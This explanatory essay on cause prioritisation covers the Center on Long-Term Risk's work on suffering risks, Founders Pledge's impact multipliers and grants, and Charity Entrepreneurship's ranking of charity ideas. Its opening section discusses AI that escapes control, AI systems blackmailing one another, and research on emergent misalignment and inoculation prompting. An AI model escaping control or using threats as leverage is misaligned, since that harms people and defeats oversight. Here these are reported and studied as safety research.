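A nuclear war would set technology back, while a superintelligent system that escaped control would probably advance it and spread through space in pursuit of its own goals. Human extinction from AI would therefore not remove the risk of astronomical suffering (s-risk). Kaj Sotala and Gloor argued in a 2017 paper, *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, that s-risks are comparable to extinction risks in severity and probability. The Center on Long-Term Risk's list of the institute's work, *Future Suffering & Macrostrategy*, also includes an essay by Tomasik that leaves open whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering.

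An AI with no concern for suffering might create minds that suffer. It could build vast numbers of robots or internal programs that learn through something like pain, or run detailed simulations of evolution for research. Several such AIs might also fight or blackmail one another. Whether this would cause digital minds to suffer depends on whether they can feel anything, but Gloor thought that even a 5% or lower chance that they can would matter at this scale. An AI with compassionate goals could prevent much of this suffering, for instance by running fewer simulations or accepting slightly less efficient machines.

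Alignment, the work of giving AI the goals its makers intend, therefore looks good on downside-focused views. The complication is that partial success may be worse than complete failure. Gloor described several such near misses:

- The developers succeed in giving an AI their own values, but those values are cruel or badly thought out.
- They fix a definition of suffering too early, and the AI creates digital minds that the definition overlooks.
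- They ask for as many happy minds as possible and get as many minds as possible, some of them miserable.
- Their AI competes with a hostile one, which threatens to do whatever humans would find most terrible.

A system with a random goal would have less reason to fill the universe with minds. Gloor expected most flawed attempts to cause no more suffering than ordinary uncontrolled AI, but the worst might cause far more.

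For this reason, the institute promoted what it called "fail-safe" AI safety. Ordinary alignment research aims at a very good outcome, while fail-safe work tries to ensure that a failed attempt does not produce enormous suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk considered this work more neglected. Gloor's examples included systems that people could correct, and a first generation of AI with limited effects that would reduce the pressure to race. He also thought that early designs should not try to encode human values completely. He judged alignment work to be roughly neutral or slightly positive for downside-focused views if people gave little attention to the worst failures, and strongly positive if they gave them a lot.

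### Cooperating with people who hold other values

The institute rejected the idea of welcoming human extinction, although someone who considered only the argument about suffering might welcome it. Gloor wrote that downside-focused altruists should not increase extinction risks. His reasons were partly moral, since he thought people have duties to respect one another's life goals as well as to reduce suffering. They were also strategic, because groups with different values can each get more of what they want if they avoid work that harms the others and favor work that benefits several of them. AI policy, AI safety and international cooperation all meet both conditions.

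People with unusual values need such compromises more than most. Tomasik thought that, from a suffering-focused perspective, humanity would be better off never developing human-level general AI. But he expected humanity to develop it anyway, and he gave some weight to other people's hopes for it. His best prospect was to make its development more humane. He also expected wiser future people to make concessions to a minority that cared mostly about suffering, much as a democracy usually treats minorities better than a randomly chosen dictator would.

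Until 2018, researchers who worked on s-risks had little contact with those who worked on extinction. The institute's parent charity, Effective Altruism Foundation, then developed two sets of communication guidelines with Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy. One encouraged other authors to mention the priorities of people concerned with s-risks. The other asked those people to write about pessimistic views of the future with more nuance and to mention moral uncertainty and cooperation. Open Philanthropy also gave the foundation $1 million over two years, and the foundation had expected the guidelines to increase interest from major funders, so it is hard to separate principle from financial interest. The foundation conceded that it should have sought more feedback and published the full guidelines sooner.

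### Conflict between AI systems

By 2019 the researchers had narrowed their focus to s-risks from conflict. The statistician Jesse Clifton wrote most of their new agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*. Its preface, as quoted by the Effective Altruism Foundation, divides s-risks into those from malice, accident and conflict, and describes those from conflict as among the most important, tractable and neglected. It highlights threats against altruistic values by powerful AI systems or people using them, and cites the Cold War as a precedent for dangerous threats.

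Alignment alone does not solve this problem. An AI that cares about human welfare is an attractive target for blackmail, because a hostile system can threaten to create suffering unless the caring AI gives in. If it refuses and the hostile system carries out the threat, the result may be worse than if neither had cared about human welfare. The agenda therefore covered how AI systems could make believable promises and bargain without fighting.

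One proposal was to give an AI a surrogate goal. The AI would treat some harmless event as if it were as bad as the outcome it was originally meant to prevent, so that a blackmailer would threaten the harmless event instead. This only works if the change does not make the AI an easier target and the blackmailer has no reason to prefer the original threat. The broader idea is a safe Pareto improvement, a change in how parties bargain that leaves none of them worse off than under their original approach, however the bargaining turns out.

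The Center added research on malevolence as a second focus for 2021, and by 2022 it also had a program on whether people should cooperate with distant agents who reason as they do. For 2025, Mia Taylor and Tristan Cook moved most of the effort to experiments with language models, partly to build relationships with AI companies and other safety researchers (Taylor and Cook, 2025, *2025 Plans*). They had taken over that January, when Clifton stepped down as executive director, and Taylor left in August.

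By December 2025 the Center on Long-Term Risk had two main research programs. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025) describes the first as a study of how language models acquire malicious personas. The Center's researchers contributed to the original paper on emergent misalignment, the finding that a model trained on narrow examples of bad behavior can become malicious much more generally. They also led work on inoculation prompting, in which training prompts openly ask for the bad behavior so that the model is less likely to adopt it elsewhere. An unpublished study tests whether training on zero-sum games makes models spiteful.

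In the second program, staff were drafting policies that would make future AI systems more likely to use safe Pareto improvements, and they planned to turn these policies into practical requests to AI companies in 2026. The Center sought $400,000 for that year, partly to hire one to three researchers for the experiments.

### Objections

Many people do not accept suffering-focused ethics because they think happiness and suffering count equally, and that giving up a vast, mostly happy future to spare a small share of its inhabitants from suffering would be terrible. Gloor acknowledged that more people seem to adopt upside-focused or strongly extinction-averse values after studying the arguments. He could reply that a donor need not be sure of suffering-focused ethics to act on it, since AI safety work aimed at the worst failures appeals to both sides. That is a good case for such work, but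 it doesn't show that a donor who weighs happiness and suffering equally should rank it above preventing extinction.

An undecided person might prefer to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants settle the question, since they could decide not to colonize space if they conclude that suffering matters most. Gloor answered that careful, compassionate descendants are the least likely to cause astronomical suffering. Most of the danger, he argued, lies in futures where such people are not in charge, and keeping humanity alive does nothing to prevent those futures. I think this reply succeeds against the simple version of the argument. Gloor conceded that our descendants will know more than we do, and that this still raises the value of survival for anyone with a reasonably large credence in upside-focused views.

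The probabilities are harder to defend. Very bad futures seem to require several specific things to go wrong, while people will try to bring about good ones. Gloor agreed that futures consisting almost entirely of suffering are probably very rare, but noted that a vast civilization in which 1% of people suffer greatly would also count as an s-risk. He also argued that many separate paths could lead to disaster and that people underestimate their combined probability. Ten independent paths with a 1% chance each give a combined chance of about 9.6%, but with a 0.01% chance each they give only about 0.1%, and nobody knows which figure is closer. Factory farming and war show that indifference and conflict can cause suffering on a large scale, but they provide little evidence about digital minds.

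Some of the institute's own work also weakens the case for giving the far future priority. One of its papers considers the possibility that we live in one of many copies of a short-lived simulation. If we do, any help we give others now is repeated in every copy, which makes short-term help much more important relative to work on the far future.

No test can show whether an essay about the next million years is right. Tomasik's method of tracing side effects can also undermine his own recommendations, since better cooperation might speed up AI or help a cruel alliance hold together. His altruist in 1800 looks wise partly because we know what happened later. Tomasik accepted that even well-meant projects could do harm, but argued that ignoring long-run effects does not make them go away.

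The recent experiments make part of the argument testable. A researcher can measure whether a training method makes a model malicious, and other groups can repeat the measurement, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done in follow-up work on emergent misalignment. Researchers still have to judge whether a less malicious model in 2025 lowers the chance of astronomical suffering. The Center on Long-Term Risk separately studies when its own interventions might backfire, and it planned to hire one person in 2026 to continue that research.

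## How does Founders Pledge choose when it cannot estimate cost-effectiveness reliably?

Researchers at Founders Pledge compare giving opportunities with one another because they do not trust estimates of what each achieves per dollar. They list the features that should make one option several times better than another, estimate the size of each advantage, and multiply the estimates together. Like Tomasik, they think many effects of a donation cannot be traced, but they still have to tell entrepreneurs which charities to fund.

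### Members with different causes

The entrepreneurs who join Founders Pledge care about different problems. According to *How to Evaluate Relative Impact in High-Uncertainty Contexts* (2023), an update from the organization's climate team, the team takes a donor's concern about climate as given and then looks for the best use of the money, without trying to satisfy the donor's other preferences. An organization that works this way needs research on every cause its members care about, but it does not have to decide which cause is best.

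The researchers also run funds that anyone can give to. The Climate Fund is much larger than the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which covers war between great powers, nuclear war, AI and biological risks (Ruhl, 2022). A third, the Patient Philanthropy Fund, invests donations until they can do the most good, which may be decades away. Demand for this kind of advice may grow. In *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, Allardice and Goldberg (2026) warn that the new donors are entering a broken system, though Goldberg has an interest in saying so as president of Founders Pledge.

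### From a reference option to a ratio

An impact multiplier, as Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the right of boom* defines it, is a feature of the world that makes one funding opportunity more effective than another. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Choose a reference option, such as an average climate donation or paying someone to plant trees.
2. List the features that should make another option better than the reference.
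3. Estimate each advantage as a ratio.
4. Multiply the ratios, after allowing for any overlap.

When factors are multiplied, a single zero makes the whole product zero. This happens, for example, if a donation only replaces money that someone else would have given. Adding up scores, as Charity Entrepreneurship does in its weighted factor models, does not have this effect.

Ackva, Sandkühler and Buxton-Walsh (2021), in *A guide to the changing landscape of high-impact climate philanthropy*, named eight multipliers. They left most of them without a number, to avoid false precision, but they gave some rough sizes:

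| Multiplier | Why it should raise impact | Rough size |
|---|---|---|
| Neglectedness | Nobody else is likely to pay, and the first efforts achieve most | 10 or more |
| Advocacy | Society spends about 100 times as much on climate as philanthropists do | Not given |
| Global diffusion of technology | Other countries adopt a technology once it is cheap | Not given |
| Trajectory changes | Some decisions, such as building a coal plant, last for decades | Not given |
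| Catalytic growth | Money for fundraising or management helps a small group grow | 5 to 10, before a discount of 2 to 4 |
| Risk neutrality | Other donors avoid options that may fail | 1.5 in a coin-toss example |
| Patience | Other donors want quick results | Not given |
| Policy additionality | Binding targets would deliver some emissions cuts anyway | About 5 between rich and emerging economies |

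Discounts can shrink a multiplier substantially, as with catalytic growth. A small group that grows faster may attract other donors' money, but it may also fail, or grow too late to affect decisions about long-lived infrastructure. After discounting, the multiplier ranges from 1.25 (the lowest estimate with the highest discount) to 5 (the highest estimate with the lowest discount).

The case for innovation rests mainly on solar power. Germany subsidized solar panels when they were expensive, which barely reduced German emissions but helped make panels cheap everywhere. Ackva and colleagues cite an estimate that 32% of the worldwide solar adoption due to better technology would not have happened without the subsidies. They suppose that better innovation policy could avoid 100 billion tonnes of emissions. The European Union has about 20% of the world's innovation capacity, measured by clean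 energy research spending, so they assume its policies could influence 20 billion of those tonnes, or about five years of the EU's own emissions. Germany is a favorable example, however, because we know that solar succeeded.

Some work also does the most good in the worst scenarios. The 2021 guide gives a 3% probability to the hottest scenario, with about 5°C of warming, and 9.5% to the mildest, with 1 to 1.5°C. An extra tonne of carbon dioxide does about 28 times as much damage in the hottest scenario as in the mildest. Weighted by probability, the damage is 0.03 × 28 = 0.84 units in the hottest scenario and 0.095 × 1 = 0.095 in the mildest, a difference of almost nine times.

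In a very hot world, the popular solutions have probably also failed. In an invented example from the same guide, mainstream clean technologies have a 50% chance of failing overall, but an 80% chance of having failed if the world is on course for 6°C of warming. Advanced nuclear power would then be useful in the futures where avoiding emissions matters most. Founders Pledge calls such options "hedgy", and by 2023 it was treating hedginess as a separate factor.

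### Why a comparison may be easier than an estimate

Ackva, Phelan and colleagues (2023), in *How We Think about Expected Impact in Climate Philanthropy*, explain why they distrust absolute estimates. A donation to a climate campaign has to pass through four uncertain steps:

- Nobody else would have paid. The chance may be 20% or 60%, a factor of 3.
- The campaign changes policy, which is uncertain by a factor of at least 10.
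- The policy works at home, with another factor of 10.
- The effects spread abroad or last for decades, with another factor of 10.

Multiplying these gives 3 × 10 × 10 × 10 = 3,000. Trials can reduce the uncertainty about malaria nets, but no trial will show a donor in time how a new energy technology will spread over 30 years.

Much of this uncertainty applies equally to similar options. Suppose one charity campaigns for alternative proteins and another for low-carbon cement, and the good they do per dollar is s × a and s × b respectively, where s is the unknown success rate of policy campaigns. Dividing one by the other cancels s and leaves a/b, so a donor can know which charity is better without knowing how much good either does.

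The authors try this on two fictional organizations. Organization A campaigns in Europe for machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Organization B supports geothermal energy from very hot rock in the United States. They compare the two on seven factors:

- **Advocacy:** both do it, and the multiplier is somewhere between 5 and 20 for each.
- **Innovation:** both rely on it, so neither has an advantage.
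- **Technology:** geothermal is more cost-effective in over 90% of simulations.
- **Region:** Europe and the United States have similar capacity for innovation.
- **Worst scenarios:** they put A between the 20th and 40th percentiles and B between the 60th and 80th.
- **Strength of the organization:** about equal.
- **Chance that nobody else would pay:** slightly higher for B.

The average result is 123 for B and 3.7 for A, a ratio of about 33, although Ackva and colleagues call it about 40. B scores higher than A in 91% of simulations. They conclude that several pieces of weak evidence can together support a fairly confident comparison.

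The example supports that conclusion only to a limited extent. The technology comparison alone favored B more than 90% of the time, so the other six factors added little or no confidence. The percentiles are also a problem, since an option at the 70th percentile for hedging is not necessarily 70/30 times as valuable as one at the 30th. The authors describe that part of the model as preliminary.

For an unknown to cancel, the options must also be alike. The 2021 guide compares funding advocacy with planting trees, but the unknown success rate of advocacy affects only one side of that comparison, so it does not cancel. A donor choosing between the two has to estimate that rate.

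### Three multipliers of three

Whether several weak pieces of evidence add up to strong evidence depends on how their uncertainties are related. For example, an option might have three multipliers, each with a median of 3, a 90% interval from 1 to 9, and a lognormal distribution, meaning its logarithm follows a bell curve. With only one of these multipliers, there would be a 5% chance that the option is worse than the reference.

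The product of the three multipliers has a median of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 however they are correlated, but its interval depends on the correlation. On a logarithmic scale, each multiplier's interval extends ln 3, or about 1.1, on either side of the median. If the multipliers are independent, their uncertainties combine as the square root of the sum of squares, so the product's interval extends √3 × 1.1, or about 1.9. This is a factor of 6.7 in each direction, so the interval runs from about 4 to 181. The chance that the option is worse than the reference drops from 5% to about 0.2%.

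If the three are perfectly correlated, they are all high or all low together. The distances simply add up to 3 × 1.1, a factor of 27 in each direction, so the interval runs from 1 to 729. The chance that the option is worse than the reference is still 5%, exactly as it was with one multiplier. The second and third pieces of evidence have raised the median but have made the donor no surer that the option is better at all. (Correlation raises the average, from about 53 to about 201, because in a few cases all three multipliers are very high. A donor who cares only about expected value would not mind it.)

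The same calculation casts doubt on the factor of 3,000. Ackva and colleagues say they can multiply the four ranges because the uncertainties are independent. But if each range is a 90% lognormal interval, multiplying them is right only when the uncertainties are perfectly correlated. Independent uncertainties would give a 90% range of about 63-fold. Ackva and colleagues consider their factors of 10 conservative, so the true range may be wider, but on their own figures an absolute estimate is less hopeless than they suggest.

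Founders Pledge's own model does allow for correlation. The 2023 methods update describes an R program that simulates thousands of possible states of the world and ranks every way of dividing a budget among the available grants. The program also shows which uncertainties could change the ranking. In one illustration, learning more about campaigns that introduce new policy ideas was about ten times as useful as learning more about particular technologies. Such comparisons help the team decide what to study, even if the estimates of impact are poor.

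### The climate grants

The first large test came after Joe Biden won the 2020 presidential election. Founders Pledge quickly gave $850,000 to the Clean Air Task Force and $400,000 to Carbon180, which both campaign for technologies that few other donors support. According to Ackva and colleagues, the 2021 infrastructure law contained $3.5 billion for capturing carbon dioxide from the air and $30 billion for clean energy measures that the Clean Air Task Force had promoted. They thought the two groups had plausibly made a significant difference, since these technologies had few champions on the left. But the bill had many supporters, and nobody can observe what it would have contained without the grants.

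As more money arrived for American climate policy, the team funded work in other regions. It paid for the Clean Air Task Force to expand into Asia, the Middle East and Africa, and supported a new German group, Future Cleantech Architects. Developing new technology and preventing new coal plants protect against different failures. If countries build many coal plants that last for decades, new technology will arrive too late to replace them, but work that prevented others will have been especially valuable. Founders Pledge calls funding both kinds of work "robust diversification".

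In 2025, political risk became the main concern. Founders Pledge's *Meeting the Moment* (2025) describes how Breakthrough Energy, the largest funder of energy innovation policy, suddenly closed its policy program in March. Within a month, Founders Pledge gave $3.5 million to set up the Innovation Initiative, where some of the former staff could continue their work. Other grants provided $2 million for research on staff cuts at the US Department of Energy and $1 million for efforts to save the department's Loan Programs Office, which lends to new energy projects.

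By far the largest investment, $22.8 million, went through DEPLOY/US to conservative groups that work on climate and clean energy. The whole right-of-center field had been receiving about $30 million a year, less than a tenth of what some single left-of-center groups received. Founders Pledge argued that progress that depends on one party is lost when that party loses power. It had started funding these groups in 2023, well before the election that made the argument popular. A grant this large also makes conservative climate groups a less neglected target for later grants.

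Outside the United States, the fund gave $5 million to Quantified Carbon, which studies how to run young Asian coal plants on clean energy, and $1.2 million to a hub for European innovation policy. It granted $38.8 million in 2025, more than half of its $67.5 million total to date. Founders Pledge now aims to spend new donations within a year of receiving them, apart from a $10 million reserve. For 2026, it planned to give at least $40 million and do more work in China, Japan and South Korea, while leaving room for ideas that have not yet emerged.

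The evidence of success is uneven. Congress preserved the Loan Programs Office after DEPLOY/US coordinated eight conservative nonprofits to defend it. But Donald Trump's energy secretary also praised the office as "lean and efficient", so it also had support within the administration. In Europe, Founders Pledge says its investment in the policy hub is already producing results and cites the Clean Industrial Deal as an example, but the European Commission published that plan in February 2025, before the grant began in April.

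### Nuclear war and AI

Founders Pledge then applied the method to nuclear weapons. Most donors in that field try to prevent a nuclear war from starting. "Right of boom" work deals with what happens after the first weapon explodes, such as how to keep a small exchange from becoming a large one. Founders Pledge argues that this work is an important part of reducing the risk and that philanthropists have severely neglected it, possibly for ideological reasons, so it treats the work as an impact multiplier. The reasoning resembles the case for hedging in climate, because this work matters most if the mainstream solution, deterrence, fails.

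The largest grant in the 2025 portfolio follows from this research. According to the *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025), Founders Pledge staff helped Jeffrey Lewis, a nuclear weapons expert, design a project on how to end a nuclear war, and then gave the project $400,000. Founders Pledge also started the Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers with three other funders, because many good projects are too large for one donor. The consortium received nearly 500 applications in its first call for proposals and gave $5.44 million to 12 of them.

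On AI, Barnes (2024), in *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, presented a guide for philanthropists that comes with a 140-page technical report. Barnes had worked on AI policy in the British government that year and came away convinced that governments were unprepared. He expected general, highly capable AI within a couple of decades and possibly within a few years. The companies building it were racing without enough caution, he argued, while governments lacked expertise and were vulnerable to lobbying. Donors therefore had a gap to fill. Founders Pledge's *New research and recommendations on Advanced AI* sets out four areas for them to support:

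- making the world more resilient to shocks
- improving governments' capacity to deal with AI
- coordinating the major players
- technical safety research

It recommended one organization for each area: FAR AI, the Institute for Law and AI, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Effective Institutions Project.

The fund's own grants in 2025 were narrower. It gave about $1.68 million to ten projects. Seven, worth about $990,000, concerned AI, and the other three concerned nuclear weapons. None funded technical safety research. Most of the AI money went to unofficial talks between experts from rival or allied countries, including $200,000 for American and Chinese experts on AI and biological risks. Another $250,000 paid for talks among experts from the United States, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, because the three Asian economies control much of the equipment needed to make advanced chips.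 Smaller grants supported journalism about AI and training for arms control negotiators.

Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* treats cooperation between great powers as necessary for getting through the arrival of transformative technology safely, and by September 2026 the staff had organized the whole program around this idea. Philanthropists give only $1 million to $4 million a year to unofficial diplomacy that involves the United States, and Founders Pledge is one of the largest donors. It claims an advantage over bigger funders because their money can be too slow or too closely associated with particular people. On AI, the program now funds work that connects safety research to policy, such as tools for evaluating and controlling AI systems and exercises that prepare policymakers for more capable ones.

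Unofficial diplomacy receives little funding, which is a reason to think that an extra grant would pay for talks that would not otherwise happen. But low funding is not evidence that the talks make a war or an AI catastrophe less likely. The climate team can at least check whether a law passed or a technology became cheaper. The effect of a conversation between retired officials is harder to check, because it may matter only in a crisis, and the crisis may never come.

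### Where the method is weak

Double counting is the easiest mistake to make. The 2021 guide warns that some of the multipliers overlap, so donors should not simply multiply them all. Its list contains several examples. The global spread of technology is one kind of trajectory change. Patience and risk neutrality raise impact because other donors avoid slow or risky projects, so both are forms of neglectedness. One of the five arguments for advocacy is also that donors probably neglect it. If three multipliers of 3 all describe the same advantage, the correct total is 3, but multiplying them gives 27, which is nine times too high.

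The organization replies that its simulations can represent correlated uncertainties. That makes the interval reflect the uncertainty better, but it does not remove an advantage that the researchers have counted twice. To do that, they would have to define factors that do not overlap, for example by asking how much advocacy achieves given the funding it already has.

Founders Pledge argues that ordinary cost-effectiveness estimates leave so much freedom in choosing a model that almost any project can look good. It wrote in its 2023 methods update that, in crowded parts of climate philanthropy, the most likely explanation for any claim of "highest impact" is that the claim is false. Choosing multipliers leaves some of the same freedom, so a researcher who already likes a charity can find ones that justify it. Neglectedness is especially flexible, because there can be good reasons for a lack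 of funding.

Ackva and colleagues address the problem with neglectedness in two ways. They look for a bias that would explain the lack of money, such as the environmental movement's old hostility to nuclear power, and they check the importance of a technology against expert assessments. The second is the better safeguard, since a determined researcher can usually find a bias. By 2023 the team had also adopted a minimum list of factors to consider for every grant, including some that count against it, such as existing policies that would cut the same emissions. A fixed list reduces the temptation to consider only the factors that favor a grant. Publishing the scores before making each grant would reduce it further, but Founders Pledge's 2025 impact reports contain reasons for the grants and no multipliers.

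The last weakness matters most to a donor who has not chosen a cause. Each multiplier compares a grant with a reference option, and the reference option differs by cause. Suppose a climate grant is 27 times as good as the average climate donation and a nuclear grant is 5 times as good as the average nuclear donation. If the two average donations do equal good, the climate grant is better. If the average nuclear donation does ten times as much good as the average climate donation, the nuclear grant is better, by 50 to 27. The donor cannot tell which grant is better without knowing how the two averages compare. Even within the catastrophic risks program, the researchers have no shared measure like avoided climate damage for comparing arms control training with journalism about AI.

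Founders Pledge answers that its donors have to choose between options, and that comparing similar options helps them do so. This is a good answer for a member who has already chosen climate. The climate team also takes some care over absolute estimates, and describes a grant as extremely cost-effective only when it looks so even on very pessimistic assumptions. But the 2021 guide says that advocacy might avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide for $0.001 or for $10, and that this "doesn't really matter". At those prices, $1 million would avoid a billion tonnes or 100,000 tonnes. A donor choosing between climate advocacy and malaria nets needs to know which figure is closer.

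The split of money between the two programs follows donors' preferences, while Founders Pledge chose the grants within each fund. In 2025 donors contributed $55.0 million to the Climate Fund and $8.3 million to the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which has granted about $3.6 million since it began. Founders Pledge's multipliers do not justify giving climate more than six times as much as nuclear war, AI and pandemics together.

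## How does Charity Entrepreneurship rank hundreds of charity ideas?

Charity Entrepreneurship looks for charities that nobody has started yet and recruits people to start them, whereas Founders Pledge chooses among existing organizations. Its researchers rank ideas and publish reports on the best ones. Each training program accepts 10 to 20 people from thousands of applicants. Participants spend two months choosing an idea and a co-founder, then ask a network of about 30 donors for a first grant. According to Charity Entrepreneurship's *Report & Audited Financial Statements 31 March 2025* (2025), the organization has been named Ambitious Impact since February 2024, but its training program is still called Charity Entrepreneurship.

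### From 1,200 ideas to eight

In 2019 and 2020 the researchers worked on four causes: animal welfare, mental health and happiness, family planning, and health and development policy. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Our Research Process 2019/2020* sets out the plan:

| Stage | Ideas per cause | Time per idea | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting ideas | About 300 | 5 minutes | 100 |
| First sort | 300 | 20 minutes | 400 |
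| Short review | 30 | 2 hours | 240 |
| Full report | 10 | 80 hours | 3,200 |

More than four-fifths of the time was for the last 40 ideas, from which the researchers expected to recommend eight.

In the first sort, Charity Entrepreneurship spent five minutes on each of four methods: a cost-effectiveness analysis, expert views, a weighted factor model and "informed consideration", which is close to educated intuition. Five minutes is too short to interview anyone, so the researchers asked each expert about several ideas at once. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Informed Consideration* suggests reading about the whole cause for 20 hours, then taking one minute per idea to guess how likely the organization is to recommend it.

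The researchers combined the four results by averaging each idea's percentile ranks. They had considered z-scores, which measure how many standard deviations a value lies from the average, but Charity Entrepreneurship's *Idea Sort Report* explains that extreme values distorted them. The quick cost-effectiveness scores went as high as 723 million, which made the standard deviation so large that two other ideas, with scores of 125,000 and 0.3, had z-scores only 0.0004 apart. The percentile ranks of the three ideas were 99, 95 and 16.

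Percentiles discard most of the nearly 6,000-fold gap between the top two scores. The researchers accepted this because they thought that very high scores from a five-minute estimate were almost certainly mistakes. They knew they might undervalue a truly exceptional idea, but expected such an idea to do well on the other methods too.

Twenty minutes may still be too little. In earlier rounds, only about half of the top charities came from ideas that had looked very strong within the first hour of research. The researchers did not study the rejected ideas any further, so nobody knows how many of them were good. Writing full reports on a few rejected ideas, picked at random, would give some indication.

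For the two-hour reviews, the researchers used one method per cause. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Prioritizing Ideas* explains that they doubted half an hour on each of the four methods would add much to the first sort. They also wanted to learn which methods best predict the final recommendations, but using a different method in each cause makes that harder. If expert views predicted the recommendations well in family planning, it could be because experts judge well or because family planning ideas are easy to judge.

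### The health policy round

The policy researchers started with 256 ideas and kept 31 after the first sort. They ranked those by informed consideration because the subject was too varied for a rigid method, then chose seven for full reports.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Top Health and Development Policy Charity Ideas We're Researching in 2020* (2020) ranked campaigning for lead paint regulation first. Lead paint damages health and incomes, only 36% of countries regulated it, and few people oppose regulation. Lobbying rich countries to fund more research of the kind effective altruists favor came second, and alcohol control came third. Voter information campaigns came last, because a meta-analysis of seven randomized trials found that they did not change voters' behavior.

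Several ideas ranked low because other groups were already working on them. The researchers thought that adding iodine to salt was very cheap and sustainable, but that too many organizations were doing it for a new one to make much difference. They also expected mass media campaigns for breastfeeding and handwashing to work, but preferred to leave them to an existing charity, Development Media International. The ranking is therefore a guide to which charities to start. A donor who used it to decide where to give could overlook a good charity whose work ranked low because the charity was already doing it.

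The lead paint idea became the Lead Exposure Elimination Project, which was founded in 2020 and which Ambitious Impact now presents to donors as a success story. This suggests that informed consideration can work, although the organization trusts that method less than its other three.

### How a weighted factor model works

A weighted factor model is a table that scores every option on the same criteria. Charity Entrepreneurship's *Weighted Factor Model* describes the procedure, which has four steps:

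1. Choose the criteria, usually between three and twelve.
2. Give each criterion a weight before looking at the options.
3. Score every option on each criterion by answering the same questions.
4. Multiply each score by its weight and add up the results.

Charity Entrepreneurship used four main criteria: the strength of the idea, what would limit its growth, how hard it would be to carry out, and its side effects. For each, researchers answered a fixed list of questions, such as how many randomized trials exist, whether money or talent would run out first, and whether founders could see progress from month to month. Fixing the questions in advance makes it harder for researchers to favor an idea they already like, and those with different hunches reach the same answer more often.

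Suppose idea A scores 9 for cost-effectiveness, 4 for evidence and 5 for scope to grow, and idea B scores 6, 7 and 7.

| Weights | Idea A | Idea B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 4.5 + 1.2 + 1.0 = **6.7** | 3.0 + 2.1 + 1.4 = **6.5** |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 3.6 + 1.6 + 1.0 = **6.2** | 2.4 + 2.8 + 1.4 = **6.6** |

Moving a tenth of the weight from cost-effectiveness to evidence reverses the result. If the weight on scope stays at 0.2, the ideas tie when evidence has a weight of one-third, and few people could justify choosing 0.3 over 0.35. Setting weights in advance stops a researcher from choosing them to favor a particular idea, but the weights may still be wrong.

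The spread of the scores also affects the ranking. If every idea scores 4 or 5 on tractability, a weight of 0.7 can separate two ideas by at most 0.7 points. If scores for scale run from 2 to 9, a weight of 0.3 can separate them by 2.1 points, so scale has more influence on the ranking even though the researcher meant tractability to count for more. The organization converts scores to z-scores to correct this, which works better for scores out of ten than it did for the widely varying cost-effectiveness estimates.

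Charity Entrepreneurship used a weighted factor model for its two-hour reviews of animal ideas because there was little hard data for a cost-effectiveness estimate and the experts were fairly divided. The model can combine a solid number, such as how many animals an idea would affect, with a rough score out of ten for how hard a charity would be to run. The researchers had also relied mainly on this method for animal charities the year before, so they could compare new ideas with old ones.

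### The hidden hundredfold difference

In a weighted factor model, no criterion can add more to an idea's total than its maximum score times its weight. Charity Entrepreneurship calls this "sandboxing" and considers it an advantage. In a cost-effectiveness estimate, one enormous number can outweigh every other factor, so an idea that might help a trillion insects could rank first even with a tiny chance of working.

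But the same cap can hide a real difference. Suppose idea A scores 9 on cost-effectiveness because it provides a year of healthy life for $10, and idea B scores 6 because it provides one for $1,000. If both work, A is a hundred times as cost-effective, but the first set of weights gives it a lead of only 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 points on this criterion. B's better evidence and greater scope to grow cut that lead to 0.2 points. If we read the evidence scores as a 40% chance that A works and a 70% chance that B does, A still does about 57 times as much good per dollar in expectation, yet the second set of weights puts B first.

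Charity Entrepreneurship has good reason to distrust hundredfold differences. Its *Cost-Effectiveness Analysis* recounts that GiveWell once found five errors that contributed to a hundredfold overestimate in a published figure for deworming. A cap makes sense early on, when the estimates are this poor. But after 20 hours of work on a cost-effectiveness analysis, a hundredfold difference should count for more than a few extra points.

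Adding scores also lets a high score on one criterion make up for a zero on another, a problem that the forum post *Weighted factor models consider using the geometric mean* describes. With the first set of weights, an idea with scores of 10, 0 and 10 would get 7.0 and beat both A and B, despite having no evidence. The post recommends a weighted geometric mean, which raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results. A single zero then makes the total zero, as it does with Founders Pledge's impact multipliers. In the worked example, with the same scores and the first set of weights, A gets 9^0.5 × 4^0.3 × 5^0.2, or about 6.3, and B gets about 6.5, so B now wins.

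### When the other methods do better

The organization never meant the weighted factor model to decide alone. In an 80-hour report, each of the four methods got about 20 hours, and the researchers planned to give them different weights:

| Method | Where the organization expects it to do better | Main worry | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted factor model | Many factors matter and hard data are scarce | Fixed questions may not fit the idea | 25 to 50% |
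| Cost-effectiveness analysis | Ideas may differ enormously and the other methods are less reliable | The highest estimates tend to contain lucky errors | 20 to 33% |
| Expert views | Numbers are hard to find but common sense is a good guide | Experts may defend their own approach | 20 to 33% |
| Informed consideration | Philosophical questions matter and have no agreed answer | It depends on one researcher's judgment | 10 to 20% |

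Cost-effectiveness analysis is vulnerable to the optimizer's curse. Every estimate contains errors, and the highest estimate probably had errors in its favor, so the top-ranked idea will usually look worse on closer study. The problem grows with the number of ideas, so it is serious for an organization that starts with hundreds.

Charity Entrepreneurship's *Expert View* warns that experts often dismiss ideas from outside their own circle, which is a problem for someone trying to invent a new kind of charity. Ambitious Impact's later guidance, *Expert interviews*, reports that many experts will not estimate a probability of success, so researchers ask them comparative questions, such as whether one program would cost more per person than another. According to the guidance, a record of correct predictions is the best reason to trust an expert, and credentials are the weakest.

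These views about when each method does better come from the researchers' experience, and the weights are judgments too. The policy round shows that the weights can matter little in practice. Informed consideration was supposed to count for at most a fifth of a final assessment, but it was the only method used to rank the 31 ideas, so it largely decided which ones got a final assessment.

### What had changed by 2026

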